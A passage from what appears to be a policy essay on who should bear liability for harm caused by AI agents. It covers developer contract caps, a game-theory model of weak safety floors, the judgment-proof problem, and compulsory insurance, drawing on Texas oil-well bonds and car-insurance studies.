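Developers promise very little of this kind in their standard terms. Reworked, a trade publication about workplace technology, reports that every major provider disclaims warranties that its model's output is accurate and excludes consequential losses. It also reports that providers typically cap damages at the customer's fees for the preceding 12 months. OpenAI supplies its services "as is". Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 also capped damages at 12 months' fees. The law firm Kingsley Napley has seen lower caps, set at a fraction of the fees.

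Suppose the start-up pays its developer $24,000 a year, and a flaw in the model leads to a $200,000 award against the start-up. Even if the start-up could show that the developer had broken the contract, which is difficult when the developer promised so little, it would recover at most 12% of the award. If the chance of such an award is 1% a year, the flaw costs the developer at most $240 a year in expected payments and the start-up at least $1,760. The cap also depends on how much the customer uses the model, not on how much damage its agent could do. An agent that adjusts valves at a chemical plant a few times a day might cost $50 a month to run, which would limit the developer's liability to $600. (The cap binds only the deployer. An injured neighbour of the plant could still try to sue the developer in tort.)

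Copyright is the main exception. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a think tank, criticised Anthropic for requiring business customers to indemnify it (cover its losses) against almost any claim connected with their access to its models. Two months later Anthropic said it would defend business customers against copyright claims. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had made similar promises between September and November. The law firm Shoosmiths finds that such indemnities are becoming more common among larger suppliers, but that these suppliers remain reluctant to cover what customers do with their products.

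This is probably the best evidence that Coase's mechanism can work in this market. Businesses feared copyright lawsuits, several developers were competing to sell to them, and the terms improved within months without a new law. But copyright was an unusually easy case. Most of the risk comes from the developer's choice of training data, so it is similar for every customer, and a customer's carelessness has a limited effect on it. Even so, Microsoft required customers to keep its content filters on. Accidents depend much more on the permissions and approval steps that each deployer chooses, so a developer that covered accidents would face the same moral hazard and adverse selection as an insurer.

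English law mostly lets developers and deployers decide how to divide liability between them. According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 treats contract as the primary way to allocate liability within an AI supply chain, and under it the parties may limit liability as they see fit. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that a developer may exclude liability for a deployer's particular use and make the deployer responsible for it. Whittaker treats how negotiations work in practice as a separate issue, and refers to *Risky Business*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's December 2025 study of how contracts pass risk down the chain.

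The law firm A&O Shearman describes a "squeezed middle" of application builders who may be liable to their customers and unable to pass that liability back to developers. They may try to pass it to their customers instead. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons warn that a start-up can repeat developers' limits on liability in its own contracts, which would leave its customers exposed. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes leftover risk moving the same way in the United States, from developers to deployers and then to consumers. National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) contrasts this pattern with *Mobley v. Workday*, where the supplier is the defendant.

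A deployer may accept a liability cap because it prefers a cheap model without a guarantee, particularly if most of its risk comes from its own settings, so caps do not prove that bargaining has failed. It is more worrying if deployers who want a guarantee cannot buy one at a reasonable price, as seems usual for small firms. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which draws on a company's database of technology contracts, concludes that suppliers are setting the terms, often in their own interest.

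Some British politicians want to limit this freedom. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that powerful developers can too easily pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to prevent harm. This seems right for flaws in a model but not for excessive permissions. The committee's leading examples, such as face recognition and the profiling of prisoners, are also not about agents. Its 20 recommendations include due-diligence duties for both developers and deployers, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules and called for a statutory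 duty on developers to prevent harm.

### Contracts priced by risk

Standard contracts can give low-risk and high-risk businesses the same terms. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, proposes that AI systems negotiate a separate contract for each business that uses agents. One AI would represent the developer and another the customer, and they would divide the risk according to estimates of how dangerous the use is. For a business automating routine work in a lightly regulated industry, the developer might cover millions of dollars beyond the business's own insurance. A hospital would get much less generous terms than a florist. Ball notes that cloud-computing companies already indemnify customers for low-risk uses, often with their own money.

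The scheme would shield developers who joined it from tort claims. Lawmakers could set minimum terms for the contracts, as they do for insurance, and developers would have to publish basic information about how they trained and tested their models. Ball does not think the contracts would suit catastrophes, such as a pandemic that began with a drug company's AI-assisted research.

The proposal addresses two of the obstacles to Coasean bargaining. Automated negotiation could make it worthwhile to draft a contract over a gain of $200. Indemnities would also help deployers compare models without testing them, because a developer that expected frequent accidents could not afford to promise much. If one developer offered to cover the first $1 million of losses from planted instructions and another offered nothing, even a restaurant owner could infer that the first expects fewer accidents. The indemnity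 would need a deductible to limit moral hazard.

A reader commenting on the essay objected that the hardest cases involve third parties, who have no duty to contract with the developer. Even if bystanders could negotiate, the terms they would accept would depend on what tort law would give them without a contract. If the law gave them nothing, they would bear the loss, even though the developer could have spent more on safety and they could not.

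The objection is strong. The pilates customer in Melbourne could not have negotiated with anybody, and a developer and a deployer can both save money by agreeing to ignore harm to such outsiders. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but a law would probably have to require it, since neither side gains by offering it. The scheme would then look a lot like compulsory insurance. A smaller change would be to remove the shield against claims by outsiders. Victims could sue either company, and the contract would determine only which of the two finally paid. The companies would then bargain over harm to outsiders as well as their own losses, at least to the extent that victims won in court.

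### A weak rule that makes agents less safe

Agreeing on a price does not help much if neither side can commit to a level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this problem mathematically, with a developer and a business that adapts the developer's technology for a particular use (the deployer here). A regulator first announces any minimum level of safety, and the two companies agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then builds an AI model with safety b0, and the deployer raises the safety of the finished product to b1.

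Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × b1, of which the developer receives a share d. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and each further improvement costs more than the last:

- Developer's payoff: d·r·b1 − c0·b0²
- Deployer's payoff: (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

The constants c0 and c1 determine how expensive safety is for each company. If either company expects to lose money, it drops out and both get nothing.

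With r = 2, c0 = c1 = 1 and d fixed at one half, the developer's payoff is b1 − b0² and the deployer's is b1 − (b1 − b0)². The deployer moves last. Each extra unit of safety brings it 1 in revenue, and the marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added, so it adds 0.5. The developer can predict this, so it expects a payoff of b0 + 0.5 − b0², which is highest when b0 is 0.5. Final safety is therefore 1.0, and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

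Now the regulator requires the deployer's finished product to have a safety of at least 0.9. The product already exceeds this, but the requirement lets the developer add nothing and leave the deployer to reach 0.9 alone. The deployer will do so because it still earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is better than nothing. The developer earns 0.9 instead of 0.75, and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

With these numbers, any floor between 0.75 and 1 has this effect. At lower floors the developer would earn less than 0.75 by adding nothing, so its behavior doesn't change. A floor just above 0.75 reduces safety the most, by almost a quarter.

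A floor above 1 cannot reduce safety in this way, because any product on the market has to be safer than the unregulated one. If the floor is 1.1, the deployer would lose money by doing all the work, so the developer adds about 0.05, just enough to keep the deployer in business. Safety rises, but the deployer earns nothing. (Above 4, the companies could not cover their costs under an equal split, and there would be no product.)

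| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deployer must reach 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and deployer 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

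Rules on both the developer and the deployer can make the product safer and both companies more profitable. Without rules, each company pays the full cost of its own improvements but gets only half the revenue they bring in, so both do too little. Both would gain from an agreement to do more, but once the developer had done its part, the deployer would earn more by breaking the agreement. Rules on both companies can enforce what they would have agreed to. An enforceable safety contract could do the same, which is why Coase's argument depends heavily on each company being able to hold the other to its promise.

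Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the deployer backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue and costs have this form. They also prove that some pair of slightly stricter floors benefits both companies. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. In their simulations, the effect persists when the companies bargain over the share and when they also choose how capable to make the product.

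The evidence is entirely theoretical, and two of its assumptions matter a great deal for agents. The first is that customers pay for safety, which is less plausible when the people in danger are strangers. The second is that the deployer can make up for anything the developer leaves out. That is roughly true of a filter for malicious web pages, which either company can install, but a deployer cannot fully compensate for an AI model that develops its own goals. In such cases the developer has less opportunity to leave work to the deployer, although the finished agent may still be unsafe.

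### From safety floors to damages

The result is about minimum safety standards rather than damages, so it does not prove that deployer liability would backfire. Once a deployer meets a minimum standard, it gains from further safety improvements only if customers will pay for them. Under strict liability for harm, each further improvement also reduces the damages the deployer expects to pay.

If the same equations have no floor, but each unit of safety saves the deployer 1 in damages, the deployer adds 1.0 instead of 0.5. The developer still adds 0.5, so final safety rises to 1.5. Strict liability on the deployer makes the agent safer in this example, but the deployer does all the extra work. Splitting the same damages equally between the companies would also produce safety of 1.5, with each adding 0.75, and would reduce their combined cost from 1.25 to 1.125.

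These figures depend on damages falling at a steady rate. If early precautions prevent most of the harm and later ones prevent little, the deployer will do more to make up for a poor model than to improve a good one. The developer would then add somewhat less than 0.5.

Under negligence, a deployer that meets the legal standard of care pays nothing, so it has little reason to go further. If courts set that standard low and apply it to the finished agent, developers could spend less on safety and leave deployers to make up the difference. If courts only ask whether the deployer took particular precautions, such as requiring approval for payments, developers cannot shift work to deployers this way, because a worse model would not require the deployer to do more. Courts would probably fall somewhere in between, since a reasonable business takes more care with a riskier tool. An insurer's minimum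 conditions for cover could create the same problem as a low legal standard.

The case for giving both developers and deployers some responsibility carries over fairly well to AI agents. Deployer liability mostly improves what deployers do, so unless customers can recognise and demand a safer model, something else has to influence the developer.

### When developers are liable for their customers' agents

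One alternative is to make developers liable too. A developer could then reduce its liability by improving its model or by selling to fewer businesses, and refusing customers is usually quicker.

Some suppliers of materials for medical implants stopped selling to implant makers in the early 1990s because of lawsuits. Vitek, a small Texas company, had made jaw implants containing a few cents' worth of Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and hundreds of patients sued DuPont. DuPont won almost all the cases, but its legal costs far exceeded its earnings from the sales, and it stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. Other suppliers also withdrew. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such lawsuits. AI developers have much more to lose by giving up customers, since selling access is a large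 part of their business, but they could easily give up a small, risky group.

Suppose a developer earns $1,000 a year from each deployer and becomes strictly liable for the harm their agents cause. A clinic's scheduling agent is worth $20,000 a year to the clinic and its patients and causes $3,000 a year in expected harm. The agent is worth having, but at current prices the developer loses $2,000 a year on it. The developer could charge the clinic $3,000 more, and the clinic would pay. But if the developer cannot tell this clinic from a more dangerous customer, it may stop serving medical customers.

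The effect would probably be milder under negligence. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for developers of general-purpose models, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. If a court considered $300 worth of checks on the clinic to be reasonable care, the developer could carry them out, keep the clinic as a customer and still earn $700. But those checks are developer controls, and to prove it was careful, a company will want records showing that it verified its customers' identities, enforced its usage rules and watched for abuse.

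Whittaker reports that under English law, the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. According to the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who is generally not liable for a stabbing. A developer may likewise not be liable if a criminal misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards or controls, or the developer failed to prevent misuse that it should have prevented. Pinsent Masons writes that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. As agents become more autonomous, developers may therefore want to know more about who is using them.

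The law can also discourage developers from supervising, as the American rule on component suppliers does. A&O Shearman notes that under English law, sending out safety updates may help create a duty of care. Liability can lead to closer supervision or deliberate distance, depending on what triggers it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect among AI developers.

Developer liability could therefore bring back the restrictions that deployer liability was supposed to make unnecessary. The more of the loss a developer expected to bear, the stricter those restrictions would be. The developer could require deployers to reimburse it for any claim, as Anthropic's terms did in 2023, but that promise is worth little from a start-up with few assets, so the developer would also want proof of insurance. If the law made the developer liable only for what the deployer and its insurer could not pay,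 vetting an ordinary booking agent might involve little more than checking that proof.

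## Deployers that cannot pay, and compulsory insurance

Proof of insurance matters most for small deployers. Three people can build an agent and sell it to thousands of customers while their company owns little more than some laptops and a few months' cash. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award.

### A $20,000 precaution that saves the firm $500

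Suppose a company with $100,000 in assets runs an agent that reorders medicines for care homes. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent makes a mistake that injures residents, causing $10 million of harm. For $20,000 a year, a pharmacist could review unusual orders, which would halve the chance. The review would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year, well over its cost. But the company cannot lose more than the $100,000 it has. Under strict liability, the review would reduce the company's expected loss only from $1,000 a year to $500, so it does not hire the pharmacist.

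*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models this kind of choice. If care costs x and leaves a probability p(x) of harm h, the best level of care minimises x + p(x) × h. A company with assets y smaller than h instead minimises x + p(x) × y. The company in the example therefore acts as if a $10 million accident were a $100,000 one.

The problem is somewhat smaller under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts considered the review to be reasonable care, doing it would save the company its whole expected loss of $1,000, which is still far too little to justify the review. A company would need about $2 million in assets for the review to be worthwhile under negligence, and about $4 million under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, argues that strict liability produces more care than negligence when precautions cost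 money rather than effort. But with these numbers, negligence works better whether the review costs money or effort.

Companies that cannot pay damages also run agents that cost society more than they earn. Suppose the agent earns the company $40,000 a year. Even with the review, it costs society $70,000 a year ($20,000 for the pharmacist and $50,000 in expected harm). The company keeps it running because the $40,000 exceeds its own expected loss of $1,000.

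The company will not buy insurance voluntarily either. Even if an insurer charged only the expected loss, $10 million of cover would cost $100,000 a year, and 99% of that premium would pay for damages that the company could never have paid on its own. Shavell finds that a company that cares only about its average return never buys such cover. A more cautious company buys it only if its assets are large enough to be worth protecting.

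### What compulsory cover changes

Now suppose the law requires the company to carry $10 million of cover, and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. If the insurer can see whether a pharmacist reviews the orders, it charges $50,000 with the review and $100,000 without. The review then saves the company as much as it saves society, so the company buys it.

If the insurer cannot see the review, it has to charge the same premium whether or not the company hires the pharmacist. The company bears none of the harm itself, so it saves nothing by hiring one. The insurer therefore expects no review and charges $100,000.

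| Arrangement | Company's yearly cost without the review | With the review | Does it buy the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1,000 | $20,500 | No |
| $10 million of cover; insurer sees the review | $100,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| $10 million of cover; insurer cannot see it | $100,000 | $120,000 | No |
| $1 million of cover; insurer sees the review | $10,900 | $25,475 | No |

(The costs in the last row include the chance of losing whatever the company has left after paying the premium.)

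The last row matters for lawmakers because a $1 million policy sounds substantial but lowers a careful company's premium by only $5,000, so the pharmacist still costs more than the company saves. The required cover has to reach about $4 million before the review pays for itself. A deductible could not replace this requirement, because the company would have to bear about $4 million of each loss, forty times what it owns.

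Compulsory insurance helps even when insurers cannot observe a company's precautions. It compensates victims, and a company whose agent earns $40,000 a year will not pay a $100,000 premium to keep it running. But whether the remaining companies take more care depends on how well insurers can monitor them.

### Insurance or a minimum level of assets

A simpler rule would let a business run certain agents only if it had enough assets of its own. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this rule with compulsory insurance. When insurers can see what precautions a company takes, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement, because it makes companies with modest assets more careful instead of only shutting out the poorest. When insurers cannot see precautions, either requirement may be better.

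Compulsory insurance works better than a minimum asset requirement when precautions make little difference and the main problem is that the wrong people take part. In one of Shavell's examples, scaled here to thousands of dollars, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm regardless of care, so the expected harm is $10,000. Two-thirds of people would gain $5,000 from the activity and the rest $15,000, so only the second group should take part. Requiring assets of $50,000 keeps out those who would gain $5,000, but also anyone with less than $50,000 who would gain $15,000. Compulsory insurance costs $10,000, which deters those who would gain $5,000 but lets those who would gain $15,000 take part if they can afford the premium.

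An asset requirement can do better than an insurance requirement if precautions matter and insurers cannot see them. In another example, a precaution costs $2,490 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss from 15% to 10%. A person with $50,000 takes it because it reduces their expected loss by $2,500, but a person with $20,000 does not because it would save them only $1,000. Requiring $50,000 in assets admits only people who take the precaution. An insurance requirement high enough to deter the poorer people would force the richer ones to buy cover as well, and they would then stop taking the precaution.

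An asset requirement might therefore suit a few dangerous uses, such as agents that control equipment at a chemical plant. It would be a poor rule for booking assistants, since a start-up with a good product may own almost nothing. Owners can also take assets out of a company soon after they are checked, by paying themselves a dividend. Shavell adds that companies can often borrow against future earnings to pay premiums, which strengthens the case for insurance. The case for either requirement rests on harm to third parties, because customers who understand the risk will already pay less for a dangerous product.

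### What happened when Texas made oil producers post bonds

An oil company that goes bankrupt can leave behind unplugged wells that may pollute groundwater, and the public often has to pay to close them. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond. A producer could deposit money with the state or buy a surety bond, under which an insurer promised to pay the state's cleanup costs, up to a limit, if the producer went out of business. The standard bond amounts ranged from $25,000 for ten wells or fewer to $250,000 for 100 or more. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums on each producer's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

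Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when a producer had first applied, possibly decades earlier. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this accident of timing to compare producers that already needed a bond with similar producers that did not need one yet.

Many small producers left. In an earlier version of the study, Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, estimated that the rule immediately pushed out about 6% of all producers, almost 70% more than would normally have left. Boomhower's online appendix to the 2019 paper gives a range of about 5 to 7 percentage points and breaks down the changes by size:

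| Outcome | Before the rule or in nearby years | When the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Leases of the smallest 60% of producers changing hands in a year | 9.0% | 15.6% |
| Their most productive leases changing hands in a year | 3.9% | 12.8% |

The smallest 80% of producers also cut their output by about 5%, while the largest 20% did not. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

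Environmental outcomes improved. Departing companies abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated, violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%, and well blowouts fell by 69%. Most of these figures compare Texas before and after the law, so they are weaker evidence than the figures showing which companies left. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was 51%, which suggests that the bonds did not cause all of the improvement.

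The rule did not end the problem. In 2024 the federal government gave Texas $80 million to continue plugging abandoned wells, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. By May 2026 the state's bill for such wells had reached a record $202 million, which Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, attributes to deeper and more numerous wells and to higher costs. Companies have also avoided the cost by transferring wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that American wells with low revenue tend to pass to companies with low revenue, which are less likely to plug them. A deployer could similarly transfer its riskiest agent to a new company with no money.

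### What happened when states made drivers buy insurance

Compulsory car insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied all the American states from 1970 to 1998, when most of them made car insurance compulsory. They concluded that insurance makes drivers less careful and leads to more deaths.

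In their 2003 working paper, Cohen and Dehejia looked at drivers who bought insurance only because the law forced them to. A simple comparison between states would be misleading, because states with many uninsured drivers may differ in other ways. Compulsory insurance laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Each one-point reduction was associated with about 2% more traffic deaths, which would imply an increase of nearly 5% from a typical law.

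However, direct estimates of the laws' overall effect on deaths were mixed, with some showing a small fall and others a small rise. One explanation is that newly insured drivers took less care, while those who remained uninsured took more to avoid being stopped by the police. The 2% figure depends on the assumption that the laws affected deaths mainly by getting people insured. The study also estimated that "no-fault" laws, which limit injured people's right to sue, increased deaths by about 6%, so reducing liability seems dangerous too.

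The amount of cover may matter as well. *On the Road Again*, a study of 48 states from 1982 to 2006, found that a 1% increase in the compulsory minimum was associated with about 0.1% more traffic deaths. Only ten states raised their minimum during those years, so the estimate depends on few changes.

### Drillers, drivers and small agent builders

Texas insurers could look up a driller's record, while car insurers in the 1970s knew little about how a customer usually drove. The bonds also left drillers with more to lose, because a company that issues a surety bond can usually reclaim what it pays from the driller, if the driller still has money. A car insurer absorbs the loss.

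Like the driller, a small agent builder could have an accident that costs far more than the builder owns. But an insurer may see it as more like the driver, because it probably has no safety record and can change its agent's permissions in an afternoon. If a mandate had the same effect on 1,000 agent builders as on Texas producers, about 50 to 70 more than usual would leave the market in the first year, nearly all of them small. Many of the companies that left in Texas had poor records, but insurers in a new industry might turn away companies only because they have no record, including some careful ones.

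The evidence from drivers may be less worrying for the smallest deployers than it first appears. Insurance cannot make the care-home company much more careless, because even without insurance, hiring the pharmacist would reduce its expected loss by only $500. Larger companies are a bigger concern. An uninsured company with $5 million in assets would buy the review, because it would reduce the company's expected loss by $25,000. If the company had $10 million of cover from an insurer that could not see the review, it would no longer buy it.

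The law can avoid this by letting companies count their own assets toward the requirement, as many American financial responsibility rules do. The company would then buy about $5 million of cover and still have most of its own $5 million at stake, so it would keep the pharmacist.

### Who ends up paying for the cover

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, makes a different objection in the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many people injured by AI systems already have health insurance. If strict liability makes the system's seller pay as well, the seller buys liability insurance for the same injuries and raises prices to cover the premium. People then pay for overlapping coverage, and they could be worse off even if strict liability makes the systems safer.

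Liability insurance is also an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell's 2005 paper cites a survey in which victims received 42% of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers. At that rate, delivering $100 of compensation costs $238. If health insurance would have paid $80 of the $100 anyway, customers would be paying $238 for $20 of extra cover and whatever safety the rule produced. Shavell therefore thinks better incentives are a stronger justification for compulsory insurance than compensation.

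Geistfeld's argument is about widening liability, but requiring insurance for existing liability would also increase the overlap between damages and victims' own insurance, because more victims would collect damages. The overlap is greatest for injuries to the agent's own users. It is smaller for a restaurant that loses income because of someone else's agent, since ordinary business policies rarely cover such a loss without physical damage. Health insurers can often reclaim their costs from an injured person's award, which reduces the double payment but adds legal work.

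Mandates may also favour large companies. An insurer might spend $5,000 studying an agent before it sells a policy, whether the agent brings in $50,000 a year or $5 million. That is 10% of the agent's annual revenue in the first case and 0.1% in the second. If a company may count its own assets toward the required cover, a bank might not have to buy any insurance at all.

Part of this disadvantage is deserved. Before the Texas bonds, small drillers could operate cheaply because they would never have to pay for their worst accidents. A mandate is meant to take away a similar advantage from small deployers by charging them for the harm they are likely to cause. But the fixed cost of underwriting is a real handicap, which standard policies for simple agents would reduce. Exempting small businesses would defeat the mandate's purpose because they are the least able to pay, so any exemption should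 depend on how much harm the agent could do.

### Designing a mandate

No country or American state appears to have required insurance specifically for general-purpose AI agents by early December 2026. The closest laws concern vehicles. California, for example, requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to have $5 million of insurance, a bond of the same size or proof that they can pay that much themselves.

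In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for a broader law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to insure, with maximum compensation of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses. The business controlling a system's operation would have needed cover for the system's use, and a company providing continuing technical support would have needed cover for its services. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance out of its 2022 proposal on AI liability, promising only to consider them again later. The new Product Liability Directive does not require insurance either.

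A law requiring insurance for AI agents would first have to specify who must buy it. A start-up that sells an agent is usually a better choice than a clinic that uses it, because the start-up sets most of the agent's permissions and one policy can cover all its customers. That policy could also cover the clinic's liability for harm caused by settings the clinic chose. A company that builds an agent for its own use would buy its own insurance.

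The required cover should depend on what the agent can do. A booking assistant might need a few hundred thousand dollars, while an agent that orders medicines would need several million. Federal rules for American trucking companies similarly set a minimum of $750,000 for ordinary freight and $5 million for some dangerous cargo. Those minimums have not changed since the 1980s, so a mandate for agents should rise automatically with costs. Requiring full cover for the worst imaginable accident may be too much, because some worthwhile businesses could not afford the premium. If insurers refuse to sell the required policy at any price, deployers cannot legally use the agent.

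Requiring insurance for every agent would probably be a mistake. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) prefers a narrow mandate with high cover to a broad one with low cover. Trout works for an AI insurance company and writes about the developers of the most advanced models, for whom the mandate would focus on catastrophes. Part of the reasoning also applies to deployers. Customers already punish a company for many small failures and for products that harm them, so insurance adds less in those cases. A mandate could apply to agents that move other people's money, affect medical care or control physical equipment, and exempt those that only draft emails for a person to send.

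Compulsory insurance is harder to extend to individuals. Few people would buy a separate policy before letting an assistant book a fitness class, and nobody could easily check whether they had. A company that sells the assistant by subscription could include cover in the price, but Andrew Bird's assistant in Melbourne ran on free software, so there was no such company. In cases like his, a public fund could compensate victims of uninsured or unidentified agents, though it would not make users more careful. New York and New Jersey have had such funds for road accidents.

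Deployers abroad are a larger gap. An agent run from another country can cancel bookings in Ohio even if its deployer has no customers there, so a mandate that applied only to companies with local customers would not cover that deployer. Even if an Ohio court ordered the deployer to pay, collecting the money could be slow or impossible. A policy from an insurer licensed in the United States would solve that problem, but only if the deployer had to buy one.

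Texas could enforce its rule because every producer needed a state licence each year, but most agent builders need no licence. The car study suggests that the timing of the check matters. Cohen and Dehejia found that verifying insurance at car registration reduced the share of uninsured drivers by another 1.7 percentage points, while checking it after an accident had no clear effect.

### Proof of insurance as a condition of access

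Opening an account with a model developer may be the nearest equivalent to registering a car. A deployer would submit its policy number, and the developer would confirm with the insurer that the policy was valid and covered the intended use. If the policy lapsed, the insurer would tell the developer, which would suspend access after a short warning. Most American states already require car insurers to notify the authorities when a driver's policy lapses. The check would reach many foreign deployers that a local regulator could not, because it would take place wherever a deployer bought access.

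This would also make the developer a gatekeeper again, though with a much narrower job. It would only have to check whether an insurer had agreed to cover a medicine-ordering agent, rather than judge whether the agent was safe. The check could be automatic and cost very little per customer.

A developer could still abuse the role by demanding $20 million of cover from a start-up that competes with its own agents, or by accepting policies only from an insurer that it partly owns. A law could prevent this by fixing the amount of cover for each kind of use and requiring developers to accept any policy that meets it.

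Developers would also need a reason to check properly that deployers are insured. If a developer supplied an uninsured deployer, the law could make the developer pay whatever the deployer could not, up to the amount of the policy the deployer should have had. If the care-home company had no insurance and caused $10 million of harm, it would pay $100,000 and the developer would pay the other $9.9 million. If the company had valid cover, the developer would owe nothing under this rule.

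The developer often cannot tell whether a policy matches what the agent does. A deployer could insure a booking assistant and then use the same account to order medicines. The developer might notice a large change in the traffic, but the insurer is better placed to ask what the agent does and to inspect it. The insurer could refuse to pay for an undisclosed use, but then the care-home residents would get no compensation. For compulsory policies, the law could make the insurer pay the victims anyway and let it recover the money from the deployer, as some countries do with car insurance.

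Cloud companies that resell models and companies that rent out downloadable ones would have to make the same checks. No company would check a deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Such a deployer would still be breaking the law if it had no insurance, but probably nobody would find out until its agent had hurt someone.

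## How an insurer can act as a private regulator

If a developer only checks that each deployer has insurance, the insurer has to judge whether the agent is safe enough to cover. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can do this well, and sometimes better than the government. They thought insurance could make people safer on balance, because an insurer replaces the vague threat of a lawsuit with specific precautions and a price for each. Economists had mostly thought that insurance makes people careless, a problem known as moral hazard.

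Insurers have two reasons to want safer customers. Once an insurer has collected the premium, every accident its customer avoids saves the insurer money. Requiring cheap precautions also helps it compete, because it can then charge lower premiums. In the earlier booking example, the insurer could require the $600 check on riskier actions, take $800 off the premium and still keep $150 of what the check saves it.

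### Tools before and after an accident

The most important tool is the premium. In a shorter version of the article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue compare risk-based premiums to a tax on dangerous behaviour. A regulator has to decide whether everybody must take a precaution, but an insurer can offer a discount and let each business choose. If the discount is $950, a business that can take the precaution for $600 will do so, and one that would need to spend $1,500 will not.

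Insurers need information to set such prices. They ask applicants detailed questions and verify some of the answers, for instance by sending engineers to see how a landfill handles its waste. They also give advice, because a business usually knows which precautions it takes but not how much each one reduces its risk.

A deductible leaves part of each loss with the customer, but small deployers cannot afford a large one. Insurers can also require precautions as a condition of cover, such as having a person approve every payment above $500. Refusing cover can work like denying a licence. As Logue points out in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (2015), most people need a mortgage to buy a home, and they need home insurance to get a mortgage.

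Small AI companies may face similar pressure from their customers. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that these companies need insurance to win contracts with large businesses, so they have to adopt whatever safeguards insurers require. (Dattani and Kvist co-founded an AI insurance company.) A start-up that sells a booking assistant to gym-goers faces no such demand, so an insurer's refusal to cover it would matter only if the law required insurance.

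Insurers can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. In the earlier $10 million example, an insurer that covered more than 500 of the thousand deployers, and would otherwise have paid for all that harm, would gain more than the $1 million the fix would cost the developer. It could pay the developer to make the fix, or charge less for agents built on a safer model. If ten insurers shared the market equally, none would gain enough to cover the cost of the fix.

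After an accident, the insurer investigates the claim, negotiates with the victim and usually pays for the customer's lawyers. It may also check whether the customer lied on its application. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that this is much cheaper than verifying every application in advance. If a thorough check costs $2,000, checking all 1,000 booking businesses would use up $2 million of the $2.5 million in premiums. Checking only the ten or so that have an accident would cost about $20,000, and the risk of losing cover gives all 1,000 a reason to answer truthfully.

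Insurers can abuse this power by asking vague questions, such as "Do people supervise the agent?", and later accusing a customer of answering falsely. If the law makes insurers pay victims even when a customer has answered falsely, the threat of losing cover means little to a start-up with no assets the insurer could recover. Compulsory insurance for small deployers therefore requires insurers to do more of the expensive checking in advance.

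### When the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard

Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's. In a 2025 article, Trout tries to explain when insurance reduces harm on balance and when it increases harm. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies and insures AI agents. AIUC did not fund the research, but it would gain if lawmakers relied more on insurers.

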